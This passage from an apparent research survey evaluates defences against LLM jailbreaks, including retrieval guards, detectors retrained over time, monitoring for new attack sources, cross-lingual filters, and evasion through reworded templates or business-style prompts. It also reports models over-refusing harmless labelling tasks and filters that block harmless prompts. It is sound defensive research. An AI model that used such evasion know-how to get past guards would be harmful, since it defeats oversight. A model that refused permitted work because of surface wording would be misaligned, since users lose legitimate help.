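The simple model used earlier for Safety Context Retrieval, in which a template match scores $a^2$ and a plain request on the same subject scores $\sqrt{1-a^2}$, also shows how far a variant can move before the search loses it. If an attacker edits the template so that the old and new versions have a similarity of $c$, the stored jailbreak scores only $c\,a^2$. It still ranks first when

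$$c > \frac{\sqrt{1-a^2}}{a^2}.$$

With $a^2 = 0.8$, the limit is about 0.56. Changing a few sentences of a long template would probably leave $c$ above that limit, but rewriting the template from scratch might not. A harmless question inside the original template scores $a^2$, the same as a harmful one, so the search can't separate the two and the model or guard has to.

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested a retrieval guard that learns from its own misses. The guard compares each prompt with a library of known jailbreaks. If a prompt passes this check but a second check catches a harmful answer, the system can add the prompt to the library. The researchers gave it no outside examples and ran nine attacks separately. Detection of several fixed-template attacks came close to 100% after a few additions. It stayed much lower for PAIR and TAP, whose prompts vary more, as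 the model would predict.

### Ten months of jailbreaks in date order

The best evidence on gradual change comes from *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), a study of trained detectors. Its dataset has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, all dated between February and December 2023. The harmless prompts come from WildChat, and about 900 of the jailbreaks come from Shen and colleagues' collection, after a check that removed prompts tied to a single request.

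Piet and colleagues simulated the other 3,000 from JailbreakChat, the website that supplied RePD's templates. Users could vote on the prompts there, and 188 archived copies of the site show how the votes for 76 templates changed. The researchers drew ten jailbreaks for each day. Half the draws favoured templates with many votes, to imitate novices, and half favoured templates that were gaining votes quickly, to imitate experienced users. They added a different harmful request to each template that lacked one.

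They fine-tuned a small Llama model on the first month of data and tested it on the following nine months. Without updates, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. They then retrained it every week on all the data collected so far, using either correct labels or labels from the previous week's detector. The table gives the percentage of jailbreaks caught at two false refusal rates.

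| Detector | 1% false refusals | 0.1% false refusals |
|---|---|---|
| First month only | 98.0 | 95.8 |
| Weekly retraining, correct labels | 99.8 | 99.7 |
| Weekly retraining, its own labels | 99.8 | 99.7 |

The detector could train on its own labels because the jailbreaks changed slowly. Each week's version still recognised nearly all of the next week's prompts, so its labels were almost always right. Self-training worked less well when only the first week had human labels. In that test, the detector caught 95.5% of jailbreaks without retraining, at a false refusal rate of 0.3%.

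| Retraining | Correct labels | Its own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 99.8 | 97.3 |
| Monthly | 99.8 | 95.6 |
| Every two months | 99.6 | 95.5 |

With correct labels, retraining every two months worked nearly as well as retraining every week. This weakens the case for retrieval, whose main appeal is that it can be updated quickly. On these prompts, a library that developers could update within an hour would have gained at most 0.2 points over weekly retraining.

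However, the dataset leaves out much of a jailbreak's early use, when a fast defense matters. Piet and colleagues treated the day a JailbreakChat template had the most votes as its first appearance and ignored any earlier use. The same few dozen templates also recur for months, so most of the test prompts are near-copies of earlier ones.

### Watching what a prompt does

Self-training can't help with an attack that the detector doesn't recognise. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second system, active monitoring, which detects jailbreaks by their effect rather than their wording. When an answer looks harmful, a language model separates the prompt into a template and a request, much as RePD does. The system then puts ten known harmful requests into the template and sends them to a small model. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the system reports a jailbreak.

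Active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers and falsely flagged about 1% of harmless prompts. It did worse than the retrained detector on the main dataset but much better on two automated attacks that the detector had not been trained on. Among prompts that drew harmful answers, active monitoring caught 79% of GCG attacks and 51% of AutoDAN attacks, while the detector caught 14% and 10%.

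Active monitoring would suit a retrieval library because it produces the template a developer needs for new entries. But it is too slow and costly to run on every prompt, and it misses jailbreaks written for one request.

### Why a split by date is a stricter test

The tests of Safety Context Retrieval gave the defence 100 examples of each simulated new attack. A developer facing real traffic would have to find such examples first. Testing in date order recreates some of this difficulty, because the defence can use only what existed at the time and the mixture of attacks and harmless prompts changes over time.

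A random split doesn't test how well a detector handles new jailbreaks. Suppose a template first appears in June and the dataset contains 100 prompts that use it. If a random 80% of the data is used for training, the detector will train on about 80 of those prompts before the test. If the training data stops at the end of May, it will train on none of them. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) uses the term "temporal bias" for the first situation, where the training data includes samples newer than some of the test samples.

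Splitting by date sets stricter limits on what information a detector can learn from, but it doesn't necessarily lower the scores. The detector trained on one month still caught 94.5% of jailbreaks in the final month, a far higher share than it would catch of GCG's prompts. The split in *JailbreaksOverTime* may also leak information about later jailbreaks. The detector is built on Llama 3.2, which Meta released in September 2024, so the model's original training data could have included many of these 2023 jailbreaks.

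No one appears to have tested a retrieval-based jailbreak defence on prompts ordered by date. Chang and colleagues come close by measuring their guard at 30 points as its library grows, but they space those points by equal shares of the collected material, not by date.

The closest result comes from malware detection. *AsmRAG* (2026) describes a detector that retrieves programs with similar functions. Over four successive periods covering about 18 months, its F1 score fell from 0.968 to 0.951, while a trained classifier's fell from 0.948 to 0.905. This is encouraging, but it may not carry over to jailbreaks, because new malware often reuses old code, while a jailbreak can keep its strategy and change every word.

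*JailbreaksOverTime* is public, so someone could run the missing test without collecting new data. They would fill a library with examples from the first month, add each later template after a realistic delay, and record which attacks succeeded during that delay.

### Guards outside public benchmarks

A detector can also fail on prompts from the same period as its training data if they come from a different source. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) trained simple classifiers on language models' internal states, using 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts. It compared ordinary tests, in which training and test prompts come from the same datasets, with tests on a dataset left out of training.

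The measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. With Llama-3.1-8B, AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.912, so the classifier misranked about 88 pairs in 1,000 instead of 4. The drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points across four models.

One cause is that datasets are easy to recognise. Another classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time, and 11 of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising one of these was enough to label the prompt correctly. Class-RAG's external library had the same weakness, and so does *JailbreaksOverTime*, where nearly all the jailbreaks come from forums and all the harmless prompts from WildChat. The rise in missed jailbreaks is still informative, but the detector's very high scores may partly reflect differences between sources.

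Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten ready-made guards on 1,300 public prompts and 145 written for the study. Many of the new prompts present a harmful request as ordinary business or research. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best guard overall, correctly classified 91.0% of the public prompts and 33.8% of the new ones. Young reports that every guard was less accurate on the new prompts.

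The two sets aren't comparable, though. About 500 of the public prompts are harmless, but only 10 of the new ones are. A guard that allowed everything would score about 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. The paper's totals let us roughly separate out the harmful prompts.

| Guard | Public harmful prompts caught (%) | New harmful prompts caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 90–91 | 29–36 |
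| WildGuard-7B | 84–85 | 37–44 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 21–22 | 19–27 |

The fall is real for the first two guards, which had looked strongest. LlamaGuard-3-8B's reported 26-point fall comes almost entirely from the different mix of prompts, since it caught few harmful prompts in either set. Young suggests that some guards may have been trained on the public benchmarks, but says the study can't prove it. The new set is also small, and some of its labels are debatable. For example, guards are supposed to block a prompt from a self-described vendor who asks how to access a company's vendor database.

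These prompts would probably be hard for a retrieval guard to detect too, because they are worded more like everyday office requests than stored jailbreaks. The guards also missed many of the older public jailbreaks, so an attack's age is a poor predictor of how well a guard will detect it.

### Searching across languages

A library in one language can help with another if the embedding model gives translations similar embeddings. Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, tested this with a fixed library of 13,811 unsafe English prompts. Their filter blocks a prompt $x$ if its similarity to the closest entry,

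$$s(x) = \max_{c \in C}\ \text{sim}(x, c),$$

reaches a threshold. Here $C$ is the library. The table gives the percentage of unsafe prompts the filter caught with the embedding model BGE-M3, when the threshold allowed false refusals of at most about 1%. Google Translate produced the versions in other languages.

| Test set | English | Russian | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the library | 25.6 | 22.2 | 22.8 | 21.1 |
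| Another set of prompt injections | 91.9 | 85.3 | 87.7 | 82.3 |
| JailbreakBench | 23.0 | 18.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 3.3 | 5.8 | 5.3 | 6.4 |

Translation lowered the filter's score by at most about 10 points, while its scores differed by more than 75 points between test sets. The second set contains many standard templates, and the last two contain more varied requests. On Aegis 2.0, the filter did so badly in English that translation couldn't make it much worse.

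The embedding model matters more for some languages. On the first set, when a weaker system translated the prompts into Chinese, BGE-M3 caught 21.6% of unsafe prompts and multilingual-e5-large caught 4.8%. The paper's results for the second set are less certain because two tables give quite different AUC scores for the same translated prompts.

Alanova and colleagues also report that the filter cut successful jailbreaks on the first set by 96.2% on average. It can't have done so at the strict threshold, which would have let through more than three quarters of the 500 unsafe prompts in one Russian translation, when only about eight seem to have reached the model. The reduction therefore probably came with many more false refusals.

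Adding other languages to the library creates a different problem. *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?* (2025) found that many multilingual models prefer documents in the language of the query. The preference was very strong in multilingual-E5 and weak in Nomic. With a model like multilingual-E5, a jailbreak in Marathi might retrieve an unrelated Marathi entry ahead of an English copy of the same attack.

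*The Cross-Lingual Cost* (2025) tried a simple remedy on Arabic and English documents, retrieving equal numbers of results from each language. This improved retrieval accuracy by about 3–5% with BGE-M3 and 20% with M-E5. A jailbreak library could do the same, but with only four places for retrieved examples, it could cover at most four languages.

### Harmless prompts that resemble attacks

Models often refuse harmless requests because of the words in them. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) asked models to do harmless labelling tasks, such as judging whether a text was offensive, while playing different personas. It also varied how firmly the prompt demanded an answer. With the least firm wording, Llama-3-8B refused 54.6% of the offensiveness questions and Gemma-2-9B refused 39.7%. Refusals were much less affected when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, where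 the texts were less likely to sound harmful.

Newer models seem to handle the standard tests better. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 5,914 harmless prompts from existing benchmarks and found that the older benchmarks left little room for improvement. These older benchmarks can still be useful for testing a defence, because if the model alone refuses almost none of the questions, any new refusals with the defence on must come from the defence.

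A growing library can create such refusals. In the filter that Alanova and colleagues tested, a new entry can raise a prompt's highest similarity to any entry but never lower it, so at a fixed threshold the filter can only block more. They tested the filter with a quarter of the library and with all of it, using a loose threshold and prompts from the library's own source. On prompts that Google had translated into Russian, the full library caught 90.8% of unsafe prompts, up from 77.1%, but also blocked 55.5% of harmless ones, up from 32.8%.

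A system that passes examples to a model should be less sensitive, since the model can still answer. Chang and colleagues reported that their guard, which combines a search with language models, wrongly refused 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts. But the test included few difficult cases, because only 100 of the prompts were role-play and ChatGPT wrote the prompts to be safe and legal.

Attacks that imitate ordinary work make the problem worse. If a developer added Young's business-style prompts to a library, the nearest neighbours of those prompts would include real questions from employees and researchers. Better matching would increase both detection and false refusals, unless the library also held harmless examples that the model or guard followed.

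### From the first attack to the updated library

The earlier estimate of harm during an update split the delay into the time to notice an attack and the time to respond to it. Each part involves several steps, and retrieval speeds up only some of them.

| Step | What happens | Effect of using retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A user, researcher or monitoring system notices something unusual | None |
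| Confirmation | Someone checks that the attack works and causes harm | None |
| Writing entries | The developer collects examples and adds labels or safe replies | Shorter if a few examples are enough |
| Indexing | The system computes and stores embeddings | Replaces a training run |
| Testing | The developer checks for false refusals and missed attacks | Still necessary, though a bad entry is easier to remove |

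Monitoring can help detect new jailbreak methods sooner, with or without retrieval. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) look for signs that a stream of attack prompts comes from an unknown method. For each known method $k$, they compute $p_k$, roughly the share of stored prompts that are at least as unusual for that method as the new prompt. The value of $-\ln p_k$ is 0.69 for a typical prompt with $p_k = 0.5$ and 4.6 for one with $p_k = 0.01$. They average this value over the last ten prompts for each method and take the lowest average. If even the lowest average is high, no known method explains the prompts well.

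The system raises an alarm when the value stays high for three prompts in a row. Each value is based on the last ten prompts, so the decision covers 12 prompts, and earlier attacks no longer affect it once 12 prompts from the new attack have arrived. This version detected 45.8% of unseen sources. Another version, which used the whole history of the stream, detected 64.8%, but an earlier attack could affect its results for longer. Both versions need the model's internal states and a stream of attack prompts, which a developer would first have to separate from ordinary traffic.

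Chang and colleagues automate the steps from detection to indexing by adding a prompt to the library when its answer looks harmful. When they started with an empty library and fed in a mixture of attacks, the share caught before an answer rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 attack prompts. This is fast, but the system can learn only from misses that its second check, on the answer, catches. In a separate test with a full library, on jailbreaks that had drawn harmful answers, the first check missed 13.7% and the second caught only 15.9% of those, so about five in six misses would never have reached the library this way.

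The same system also collects new prompts and papers from the web, weekly or monthly, as the developer chooses. On a monthly schedule, the system would not collect an attack published the day after a collection until about 30 days later, however quickly it could index the attack.
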